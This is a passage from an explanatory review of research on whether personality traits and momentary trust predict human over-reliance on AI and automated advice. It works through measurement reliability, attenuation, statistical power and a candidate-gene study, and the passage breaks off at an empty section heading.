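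Some traits predicted trust. Internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions determine what happens in one's life, explained 4% of the variance in trust before the task. Together with general self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope), it explained 9% of the variance on another trust scale. But none of the eleven traits Hass tested, including the Big Five, predicted how often people used the system. Their correlations with use ranged from −0.09 to 0.08.

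The multiplication rule predicts roughly this result. Internal locus of control correlated with trust before the task at 0.19, and that trust correlated with use at 0.14. The product is 0.03. The actual correlation between the trait and use was 0.055, and with 244 people neither number can be told apart from zero. (Use is also not the same as over-reliance. Letting the system decide was sometimes sensible, particularly for the harder images.)

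### Why some correlations are much higher

Hass gave participants the same trust questionnaire before and after a task in which they made 100 choices. Their answers correlated with use of the system at 0.14 before the task and 0.62 after it, so the explained variance rose from 2% to 39%. Someone who had let the system decide on 80 images would probably say that they trusted it, while someone who had seen it fail several times might have stopped both using and trusting it. The second rating partly describes what people had already done, so it tells us little about how well trust predicts behaviour.

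The correlation of 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also relies on ratings made after the task. The thesis reprints an experiment from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people assessed eight claims, such as one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI gave a verdict on each claim, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and afterwards they rated ten statements about the AI.

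Some of those statements were about reliance itself. One was about whether people would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information, and another was about whether they would hesitate to use it. Someone who had just used most of the verdicts would find it odd to say they were uncomfortable or hesitant. The original paper calls the scale a measure of trust, but the thesis calls it "subjective reliance", which makes the correlation with actual reliance less surprising.

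The overall correlation of 0.425 is also hard to reconcile with the correlations within groups. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, and the correlations between trust and reliance in these groups were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups' averages differ greatly, but these groups had similar averages for both trust and reliance. A reversed scale could explain the signs, but 0.425 would still be larger than the correlation in any group, so the true figure may well be lower.

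| Study | When people rated their trust | What counted as reliance | Correlation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hass | Before the task | Letting the system decide | 0.14 | 2% |
| Hass | After the task | Letting the system decide | 0.62 | 39% |
| Küper and colleagues | After the task | Weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% |
| Warren and colleagues | After the task | Using the AI's verdict | 0.425 | 18% |

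Timing is the best-supported explanation for the differences, because Hass compared two ratings from the same people. It can't be the only one, because the dermatologists also rated their trust afterwards and their correlation was only 0.24. The dermatologists had given their own answers first and mostly stuck to them, which left less variation in reliance for trust to predict. Hass's students, by contrast, had little medical knowledge to guide them.

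A trait has to predict behaviour in advance, so the rating taken before the task is the fairest comparison. That rating had the lowest correlation in the table, even though people were rating the system they were about to use.

### Trust just before a decision

A trust rating made before a session soon goes out of date, while one made afterwards may be a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided both problems by asking people about their trust after every decision and using each answer to predict the next decision. They note that earlier studies found propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI, but they expected that current trust would.

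They ran the test in three settings. In two of them, 30 people per setting answered school science questions with a simulated AI assistant. One version of the assistant stated its confidence accurately, and the other was overconfident. In the third, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

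The analysis covered only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped these cases by the trust people had reported after the previous problem, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each level of trust. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust level and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. Trust level also correlated with the rate of switching to wrong answers (0.50 to 0.78) and with the rate of failing to switch to right answers (−0.90 to −0.74).

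These correlations can't be compared with the ones in the table, because they are based on averages for groups of cases, and averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a trust level of 0 to 50% at a level of 10, the correlation between trust and the switch rate would be close to 1, given enough cases at each level. For single decisions, it would be only about 0.1 (if trust ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5), because at every level some people would switch and others wouldn't.

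The doctors' results give a rough estimate of how well trust predicts a single decision. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If trust was high in about half of these cases, its correlation with accepting a wrong diagnosis would be about 0.24, which means it would explain about 6% of the variance. That is a lot for predicting one decision by one person. The estimate is also specific to over-reliance, since the AI was wrong in all of these cases.

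People reported their trust before the decision, so the decision cannot have caused the rating. Reporting trust doesn't seem to have caused the effect either, because Srinivasan and Thomason found that asking people about their trust didn't change how they relied on the AI.

### Changes within a person and differences between people

Grouping by trust level doesn't show whether trust differed between people or changed within each person. Some people may have trusted the AI at 9 throughout and accepted most of its advice, while others stayed at 3 and rejected it. That would produce the same correlations, and a trait could explain it. Alternatively, everyone's trust may have risen and fallen, and their reliance may have changed with it.

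*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) separates stable from momentary trust by predicting how much a person delegates to the AI from their average trust and from each occasion's deviation from that average. The coefficient for the deviation shows whether a person delegates more when they trust the AI more than usual. The coefficient for the average shows whether more trusting people delegate more overall, which is where a stable trait would show up.

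*Trustworthy FinAInce*, which made the same split for financial advice, found that the main associations lay within people. When a person thought a message was better than the others they had seen, they also trusted it more, with a coefficient of 0.573. Multiplying this by the coefficient from trust to reliance (0.533) gives 0.31 for the whole path from perceived quality to reliance. That is about four times the 0.07 in the trait example, though the comparison is rough. The same person rated both quality and trust, and a generally good impression could raise both ratings.

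### Why a state can predict what a trait does not

Momentary trust reflects both a person's traits and later events, such as an error the AI made two questions ago, while a trait score reflects only the traits.

Suppose that half of the variance in momentary trust comes from stable differences between people and half from changes within each person. A trait that correlates at 0.30 with people's average trust will then correlate at 0.21 with their trust at a given moment (0.30 × √0.5). If momentary trust correlates at 0.24 with the next decision, as in the rough estimate for the doctors, the trait will correlate with that decision at 0.05 and explain about 0.3% of its variance, compared with 6% for momentary trust.

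Momentary trust also concerns the particular system a person is using. Someone may sensibly say on a general questionnaire that technology is reliable while distrusting the program in front of them. In Hass's experiment, scores on a questionnaire about trust in other people had no significant correlation with use of the system. Answers to questions about automation, given just before the task, had a small but significant correlation with use.

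Nobody can measure a state like momentary trust until the person is using the system. An employer therefore could not use it to choose who should supervise a machine, but a system could use it to decide when to intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong only when a person's trust was above 8 out of 10. At those moments, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower than among people who never saw such reasons. Giving the reasons every time was less effective. In another experiment, making people wait ten seconds before their final answer when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

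All of this depended on people reporting their trust after each problem, which few would do in ordinary work. The researchers therefore tried to estimate trust from what happened during the session, mainly how often the AI had been right. Estimates from their five methods correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51, so even the best accounted for only about a quarter of the variance. None could reliably identify the moments when trust was very high or very low.

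## How unreliable measures shrink a correlation

A trait may be more closely related to over-reliance than published correlations show, because researchers measure both with error. Someone might misread a question on the personality questionnaire, or accept a wrong recommendation only because they were distracted. Random errors like these obscure the differences between people and pull the correlation towards zero.

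### The attenuation formula

Score reliability is how consistently a measure ranks people. (It has nothing to do with how often the automated aid is right.) The standard theory of measurement treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error:

score reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0.65 means that 65% of the variance in people's scores is real and 35% is noise. If researchers measured the same people twice and nothing about them had changed, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.65.

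Random errors in two measures are unrelated, so they don't make the measures rise and fall together. They do widen the spread of each measure, and a correlation compares the shared movement with that spread. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much the correlation shrinks, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

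Suppose a trait truly correlates with over-reliance at 0.40. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.65 and the behavioural score has a reliability of 0.35:

0.40 × √(0.65 × 0.35) = 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.19

The trait actually explains 16% of the variance in over-reliance, but the researcher finds less than 4%. A larger sample would not solve this, because it would only estimate the weakened correlation of 0.19 more precisely. Better measures would help, especially a better measure of behaviour. A perfect questionnaire would raise the observed correlation to 0.24, and a perfect behavioural score would raise it to 0.32.

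### Short questionnaires

Experiments on automation take time, so researchers often ask only a few personality questions. In the flood-barrier experiment, ten questions covered all of the Big Five. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used three questions for need for cognition, and Küper and colleagues used six for the same trait in their study of dermatologists.

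Researchers usually report a questionnaire's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency. Alpha rises with the number of questions and with how strongly the answers correlate. The six-question scale had an alpha of 0.8, and the three-question scale had an alpha of 0.88. An alpha of 0.88 with only three questions requires an average correlation of about 0.71 between answers, compared with 0.40 for the six-question scale. Answers can correlate that strongly when the questions nearly paraphrase each other. A short scale can therefore have a high alpha because it covers only a narrow part of the trait.

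A short scale's alpha tends to fall when its questions are more varied. If the questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with each other, four would give an alpha of 0.73 and two would give 0.57. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed tests of AI knowledge, including one with 12 questions and six sub-scores. The total score had an alpha of 0.71, but the sub-scores had weak reliability. If all the questions were equally good, a sub-score based on two of them would have a reliability of only about 0.29.

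Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't show whether people would get similar scores next month. Someone in a confident mood may agree more with every statement about enjoying hard problems, which makes the answers more consistent with each other but doesn't reflect a stable trait. To test stability, researchers have to give the questionnaire again. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, repeated a 59-question measure of impulsivity after about three weeks. The retest reliabilities of its five scales were between 0.70 and 0.91 across three groups of students. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-question scale for people's tendency to verify what AI tells them, learn how it works and reflect on its use. They also found support for the scale's retest reliability.

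High retest reliability doesn't show that a questionnaire measures the right thing. People may repeat answers they remember, and someone who wrongly believes they check everything will say so both times.

### A handful of wrong recommendations

Behaviour is usually the less reliable of the two measures, because many experiments give each person only a few chances to over-rely. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Both scores use only the cases where the AI was wrong.

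Each dermatologist assessed 24 lesions and saw a wrong recommendation for five of them. Relative self-reliance counts only the wrong recommendations where the doctor's first answer was right, which was about half. The score for all 223 doctors is therefore based on 569 decisions, or about 2.6 per doctor. A doctor with two such cases can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

With so few cases, luck can create large differences between people who are alike. Suppose every doctor had the same 86% chance of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. On average, 64% of doctors with three cases each would get a perfect score, and the other 36% would look more over-reliant. With 2.6 cases each, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

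Other experiments also give each person few chances to over-rely on the aid. When an aid assessed 16 used cars and was right about 75% of them, each person saw four wrong verdicts. The participants who assessed health claims also saw four. In the flood-barrier experiment, each person made just one decision after talking to the assistant.

The weight of advice makes better use of the data, since it can include all 24 lesions. But the AI was right on 19 of them, so the average mostly reflects how doctors responded to correct advice. A more reliable score may therefore be a worse measure of over-reliance.

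### How much more trials help

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as researchers add trials. If single trials correlate with each other at r, the average of k trials has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose people's responses to any two wrong recommendations correlate at 0.10. Three recommendations then give a reliability of 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or 0.25. The table also shows the correlation a researcher would observe if the true correlation with a trait were 0.40 and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.65.

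| Wrong recommendations per person | Reliability of the behavioural score | Observed correlation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 8.0% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 9.5% |

Going from 5 to 30 wrong recommendations more than doubles the explained variance, while going from 30 to 100 adds little. But if the aid is right 80% of the time, it takes 150 trials to get 30 wrong recommendations. Making the aid wrong more often would save time, but people might notice and stop trusting it. The formula also assumes that all trials measure the same tendency equally well, but a tired or suspicious participant may behave differently by the end.

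The figure of 0.10 is an assumption, but some evidence suggests it is realistic. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from 1,621 people who gave about 40 answers each, some of them with AI advice. They estimated that deference to the AI varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.73 on the log-odds scale. Dividing the variance between people by the total variance on that scale (where chance in a single decision contributes 3.29) gives a correlation between single decisions of about 0.06 to 0.14. This is a rough conversion, because their measure of deference combines responses to right and wrong advice.

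Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset shows how much the number of questions can matter. In it, 667 people answered questions alone and then with a chatbot. The estimated correlation between the ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI was 0.34 across everyone, who had answered about three questions each on their own, and 0.64 among people who had answered six. These correlations correspond to 12% and 41% shared variance. The statistical model already allows for noise, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two samples. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about how individuals rank, because three questions are too few for that.

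### Consistency from one session to another

Reliability figures for over-reliance itself are hard to find. Küper and colleagues, for example, report an alpha for every questionnaire but none for the weight of advice or the two reliance ratios. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found that people's overreliance in the first half of a session predicted their overreliance in the second half, so the score isn't pure noise. But people may be less consistent from one session to the next.

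The closest evidence comes from a study of advice given by humans. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people play a lottery game twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants saw the odds and a video of an adviser recommending one of two colours. The adviser was helpful at first, then switched repeatedly between helping and misleading them. Most behavioural measures, including how often people followed the advice, had retest reliabilities below 0.5. Accuracy was somewhat more reliable, at 0.61.

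The reliabilities were surprisingly low, given that each person completed far more trials than in a typical study of over-reliance. To find out why, Karvelis and colleagues simulated participants whose characteristics never changed. They then tried to recover those characteristics, such as how quickly each participant updated their opinion of the adviser, from the simulated choices. For one of these learning rates, the recovered values agreed almost perfectly with the originals (0.96), although the same measure had a retest reliability below 0.5 in real people. The 153 trials were apparently enough to measure it well on a given day, but people behaved differently two weeks later. Changes in mood, motivation, energy or strategy might explain the difference, but the researchers measured none of these. The simulation also assumes that their model describes real decisions correctly.

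Adding trials to a single session can't remove this kind of variation. If half of the consistent differences between people in a session come from their condition that day, their scores in two sessions will correlate at no more than 0.50, however many trials they complete. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which followed over 250 people through several days of testing, suggests that researchers may need more than one session to measure something as stable as a trait. For the same reason, the 100-trial row in the table may be too optimistic.

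### The reliability paradox

An experiment can produce a strong average effect and still be a poor way to rank its participants. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox and demonstrated it with seven well-known laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word and respond more slowly if the word spells a different colour. One large project reproduced the effect in every attempt. Yet when Hedge and colleagues tested students twice on 720 trials, the size of the students' Stroop effects had a retest reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. In a different task, people recognised a large letter faster than the small letters it was made of. The average effect was about as strong in both sessions, but the retest reliability of individual effects was zero.

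Differences between people make an average effect harder to detect, so experimenters naturally favour tasks in which nearly everyone reacts the same way. Ranking people, however, depends on those differences. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, adds that researchers often confuse the amount of noise in a measure with the amount relative to the differences between people. The same noise does much more harm when people are nearly alike than when they differ greatly. A measure can therefore be less reliable among university students than in the general population of the same age, and the same could happen in a study that recruits only one kind of specialist.

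Automation bias could easily produce the same paradox. Imagine two experiments that each give every person ten wrong recommendations. In the first, people accept 80% of them on average, and their true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. In the second, people accept 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first experiment shows more automation bias, but its scores have a reliability of only 0.14, compared with 0.67 in the second. A true correlation of 0.40 with a perfectly measured trait would appear as 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second.

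The difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score. In one task, Hedge and colleagues measured how much arrows pointing the wrong way slowed people down. The reaction times with and without the distraction had reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.74, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. Subtracting removes much of what distinguishes one person from another (such as being fast in general) and keeps the noise from both scores. This is a problem for research on over-reliance, because researchers have to compare how people respond to right and wrong advice in order to separate good judgement from a general willingness to follow machines.

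Dividing people into groups doesn't solve the problem either. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor reliability shrinks differences between groups as well as correlations. If two groups truly differ by half a standard deviation in over-reliance, a score with a reliability of 0.35 will show a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations.

Better task design can improve reliability, though. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions of some of these tasks that gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials. A similar approach to measuring over-reliance might use wrong recommendations that about half of people accept, since one that everyone accepts can't distinguish between them.

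### The limits of correcting for noise

Researchers can rearrange the attenuation formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed one by √(reliability 1 × reliability 2). Hedge and colleagues did this for several tasks meant to measure self-control. The correlation between two of the tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.90, and another correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.25. They warn that the corrected figures are estimates, and did not intend them as a basis for statistical conclusions.

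One reason for caution is that the correction increases the uncertainty along with the correlation. Suppose a study of 223 people finds a correlation of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.18. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the corrected correlation is about 0.10 and the interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.38. The true effect could be substantial, but it could still be zero or negative.

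The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliabilities, which studies of over-reliance rarely report, and guessing them can make a weak correlation look strong. In the flood-barrier experiment, agreeableness had a coefficient of −0.14 for following the assistant. If this is treated as a correlation, the corrected value would be −0.25 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, but −0.63 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.1.

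Some correlations are also too small for measurement error to explain. One of the knowledge tests in Verí's review has an alpha of 0.83 and correlates at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge. Among 514 adults, it correlated at only 0.04 with self-rated AI literacy. Even if the self-ratings had a reliability of just 0.50, correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the correlation only to 0.06. The test and the self-ratings seem to measure different things, so lengthening them would do little to raise the correlation.

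Hass's experiment on skin-cancer screening is similar, because each student made 100 choices about whether to let the system decide. If single choices correlated with one another at 0.10, the score for use of the system would have a reliability of 0.92. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.40 would then have appeared as about 0.31. The observed correlations for the eleven traits were between −0.09 and 0.08, and with 244 people the margin of error was only about 0.12. Noise is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong effect of these traits on use of the system.

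*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) shows that a trait can predict reliance on AI when people's behaviour is very consistent. In the experiment, 558 people practised fractions with a chatbot and could ask it for the complete answer. Over nine problems, differences between people accounted for 82% of the variance in this behaviour on the statistical model's underlying scale, far more than in the data on deference to AI. For each extra point on the need for cognition questionnaire, which had an alpha of 0.90, the odds of asking for the answer were 48% lower. General trust in AI had no significant effect.

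Even so, need for cognition explained little of the difference between people. Each extra point on the questionnaire lowered the tendency to ask for answers by 0.65 on the log-odds scale, while that tendency had a standard deviation of 3.85 across people. If questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of about one point, the trait would account for roughly 3% of the stable differences in behaviour. The researchers also designed the chatbot to answer correctly, so the experiment did not test how well the trait predicts accepting wrong answers.

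## How small samples produce conflicting findings

Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, but a small sample can push them in either direction. Two research teams can therefore study the same trait in the same way and reach opposite conclusions, even if neither makes a mistake.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. At those levels, a study needs 783 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 and 85 to detect one of 0.3 (Cohen, 1992, *A Power Primer*). It needs 194 to detect a correlation of 0.2 (Pegler, 2017, *80% Power for Pearson's r .01 to .98*). Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

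Sample sizes in research on automation vary widely. In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) tested 48 people. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested 147 people in one experiment and 526 in another. The table shows what samples of different sizes can detect, treating each study as a test of one simple correlation.

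| Study | People | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true correlation is 0.1 | Power if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 | 0.28 | 10% | 27% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | 147 | 0.16 | 23% | 68% |
| Szalma and Taylor | 161 | 0.15 | 24% | 72% |
| Colombatto and colleagues, first experiment | 200 | 0.14 | 29% | 81% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 | 0.13 | 32% | 85% |
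| Hass | 244 | 0.13 | 34% | 88% |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | 0.10 | 52% | 98% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 526 | 0.09 | 63% | Over 99% |

None of these studies had 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.1. Most of the larger ones could detect 0.2, but only for a trait that works the same way in everyone and in every condition. Detecting interactions takes far more people. By Cohen's figures, a study needs 177 people in each condition to distinguish a correlation of 0.29 in one from a correlation of zero in the other. Szalma and Taylor looked for such interactions with 161 people in total.

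Low power makes studies disagree even when the effect is real. With 100 people, a true correlation of 0.2 reaches significance about half the time. If two teams each test 100 people, there is a 50% chance that only one will report an effect. The other team may then conclude that the trait doesn't matter, which is a common mistake. Cohen describes a review of journal articles from 1984 that included seven studies whose authors took a non-significant result as confirmation that there was no effect. The median power of those seven studies to detect a medium-sized effect was only 25%.

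### When a correlation settles down

A study can have enough people to show that a correlation isn't zero and still estimate its size poorly. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) simulated a population of one million people with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples from it. They started each sample with 20 people, added one person at a time and recalculated the correlation after each addition. They then recorded the last sample size at which the estimate was more than 0.10 away from the true correlation.

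When the true correlation was 0.2, estimates had settled to within 0.1 of it in 80% of samples by 238 people, and in 95% by 446. Schönbrodt and Perugini concluded that a typical study should have close to 250 people, and that fewer than 150 is rarely justifiable. Even a settled estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, which corresponds to 1% to 9% of the variance.

In one online survey, the correlation between "hope of power" and "fear of losing control" was 0.69 after 20 people had taken part and 0.26 after 274. Both values were highly significant. Some other correlations in the same survey went from significant in one direction to significant in the other as more people took part.

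A misplaced parenthesis in the original simulation's code changed how the program measured the permitted distance from the truth. The simulation's code repository, nicebread's *corEvol*, gives results with and without the error. Correcting it raises the figure from 238 to 259, so the advice to aim for about 250 people still holds.

### Why significant results from small samples are too large

Suppose a trait truly correlates with over-reliance at 0.10, and many teams each test 48 people. Their results will scatter around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and about a quarter of the teams will find a negative correlation.

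A correlation from 48 people is significant only if it is beyond about 0.28 in either direction. If the true correlation is 0.10, that threshold is nearly three times the true value, so a team can reach significance only by overestimating the effect or getting its direction wrong. About one team in ten will do so. The correlations these teams report will average about 0.35 in size, which makes the trait appear to explain 12% of the variance when it explains 1%. About 4% of the significant results will have the wrong sign. If the true correlation is only 0.05, that share rises to 17%.

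If the significant results are the ones that get into journals, readers will see only the inflated values. Psychology journals do print non-significant correlations, often in tables, which makes it possible to compare the two. In ten journals of social and developmental psychology, the median correlation was 0.17, according to *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*. Among those reported as significant it was 0.29, and among those reported as non-significant it was 0.06. (Some of this gap would exist anyway, because effects that are truly larger reach significance more often.)

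Inflated results can also lead later researchers to recruit too few people. A researcher who reads about a correlation of 0.35 will see in Pegler's table that 61 people give 80% power. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only about 12% power. It will probably find nothing, and the literature will then contain one strong effect and one failure to replicate it.

### Many traits, many outcomes and median splits

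Researchers rarely test only one correlation. Testing all of the Big Five against a single outcome, as in the flood-barrier experiment, gives a 23% chance of at least one false finding. With three outcomes, such as a questionnaire, a performance score and a physiological measure, there are 15 tests, and the chance rises to 54% if the tests are independent. In a sample of 48, if all 15 true correlations are zero, the largest observed one will typically be about 0.29. A researcher who reports only that correlation will seem to have found a real effect, even though it is due entirely to chance.

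When a study runs several tests, Cohen recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 for each. This protects against false findings but requires more people. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 then takes 1,163 people instead of 783.

A median split, which divides people into a high half and a low half, increases the sample a study needs. It discards information by treating someone just above the middle the same as someone at the very top. If scores follow a bell curve, splitting one of the two measures reduces a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.16, and splitting both reduces it to about 0.13. By Pegler's table, the required sample rises from 194 to 304 with one split and to 462 with two. Swaroop and colleagues split their outcome this way in their first experiment, calling the half of participants with the higher overreliance rates "overreliers".

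Splitting participants into high and low scorers on a trait can also create disagreements between studies. If the split is at the median, the dividing line depends on who took part, so a person in the "low conscientiousness" half of a sample of pilots might be in the high half of a sample of students. A researcher who can choose the dividing line after seeing the data also has several more chances of a significant result.

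### The flight-task study of 48 people

Yuan and colleagues had their 48 participants work on OpenMATB, a program that simulates the tasks a pilot handles at once. They measured the Big Five personality traits and studied how people worked with the automation using a complacency questionnaire, task performance and EEG recordings of brain activity. They report that people with low conscientiousness, high openness or low agreeableness were more likely to be complacent. They found no significant differences for neuroticism or extraversion.

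Small samples are common in research that records brain activity. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of sample sizes, found that half of the studies that collected new data had 80 people or fewer, and a quarter had 48 or fewer. Around 83% had too few people to detect a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power.

A study of 48 people has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least about 0.39, or 15% of the variance. If the three traits each had a true correlation of 0.2 with complacency, the chance of all three reaching significance in a single set of independent tests would be about 2%. So either the effects were much larger than in other studies, or luck and the number of possible tests contributed to the result. The null results for neuroticism and extraversion are also weak evidence of no effect, because the study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 73% of the time.

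Yuan and colleagues' result for openness conflicts with the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. Overreliers in that experiment were lower in openness and need for cognition, though neither difference was significant in the second experiment. The p-value for openness in the first experiment implies a correlation of about −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to −0.03. If Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30, just over the threshold for significance, their interval would run from 0.02 to 0.54. Each interval has one end very close to zero. A true correlation of about zero, together with some selection among many tests, would explain both findings without a theory of why openness helps in one task and hurts in another.

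Findings on agreeableness also conflict. Overreliers in the second experiment were more agreeable, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more complacency among less agreeable people. The second experiment measured acceptance of wrong advice rather than complacency, so the role of agreeableness may differ between tasks, but it would take much larger samples to show this.

The finding on conscientiousness is the most believable of the three. It fits the correlation of 0.19 between conscientiousness and monitoring in the Air Force meta-analysis, although that figure suggests an effect well below 0.28. Part of the link in the flight-task study could also come from the questionnaires, because people who like to present themselves as careful may describe themselves as both conscientious and watchful of machines.

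### A gene for automation bias

One study found a much larger effect for a stable trait, though a genetic one. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied the DBH gene, which affects the balance between the chemical messengers dopamine and norepinephrine in the front of the brain. They expected people with relatively more dopamine there to be better at catching a computer's mistakes, because dopamine supports working memory.

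The researchers genotyped 795 people and picked 100 based on two variants in the gene. Fifty had the combination that produces the least DBH enzyme, and therefore relatively more dopamine, and 50 had the combination that produces the most. In a simulated military exercise, each person had ten seconds to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. They did this 50 times alone, 50 times with an aid that was always right, and 200 times with an aid that was right 80% of the time. That gave each person 40 wrong recommendations, far more than in most experiments on over-reliance.

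When the imperfect aid was right, both groups chose correctly about 91% of the time. When it was wrong, the low-enzyme group chose correctly 86.5% of the time and the high-enzyme group 75.4%. Working alone, the two groups had scored 83.9% and 82.5%, so wrong advice seems to have hurt only the high-enzyme group. The low-enzyme group also checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group, but checked right ones no more often. They apparently noticed from the map that something was wrong, which suggests they were better at spotting errors and not just more suspicious of the aid.

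The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.31 for the effect of genotype on accuracy with the imperfect aid. (Partial eta squared is the share of variance that an effect explains, leaving out variance due to other factors.) A single gene would thus explain 31% of the differences between people, but this doesn't fit the paper's other figures. For wrong advice alone, the outcome closest to automation bias, the paper gives 12%. Over all 200 trials with the imperfect aid, the groups scored 89.9% and 87.6%, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.9 points. The difference is 0.7 standard deviations, or about 11% of the variance. The 31% comes from an analysis that combined right-advice and wrong-advice trials, but the paper's results for each kind of trial imply a combined figure of at most about 20%.

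Even 12% is too high for people in general, because the study left out everyone between the two extremes. If those people fall halfway between the two groups, and the two extreme genotypes are equally common, the gene would explain about 2% of the variance in accuracy on wrong advice if the extremes together make up an eighth of the population, and about 5% if they make up 40%. The small sample could have inflated the result further, because with 50 people in each group, a difference can be significant only if it explains at least 4% of the variance in the sample.

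Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged their sample was fairly small and called for replication, preferably in larger samples. There seems to be no published independent replication, so the best available evidence is what happened to similar claims about other genes.

Most of those claims did poorly when retested. *Most Reported Genetic Associations With General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* retested 12 variants that earlier studies had linked to intelligence, using three samples of between 1,759 and 5,571 people. Only one of 32 tests was significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the causes of depression, reports that researchers published more than 1,500 studies on over 200 candidate genes for the condition. Most of the studies had too few people, and their results conflicted. An expert panel of the US National Institute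 of Mental Health eventually advised researchers to abandon candidate-gene studies of behaviour and cognition in favour of large searches across the whole genome.

Those searches find many tiny effects. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* is about general cognitive ability, which is close to working memory, the skill that Parasuraman and colleagues thought explained their result. Scores that combined variants from across the genome predicted at most 4.3% of the variance in new samples. A single gene is unlikely to explain several times as much of the variance in a related skill.

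Some researchers still defend single-gene studies. *Highs and lows*, a study of genes and reactions to daily events, argues that a gene may have a larger effect on a basic function than on a diagnosis such as depression, which covers many different conditions. Checking a recommendation within ten seconds is arguably closer to a basic function. But claims about single genes and general intelligence, which is not a diagnosis either, also failed. Even Parasuraman and colleagues noted that meta-analyses had linked COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, only weakly and inconsistently to working memory and related abilities.

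### What larger studies leave room for

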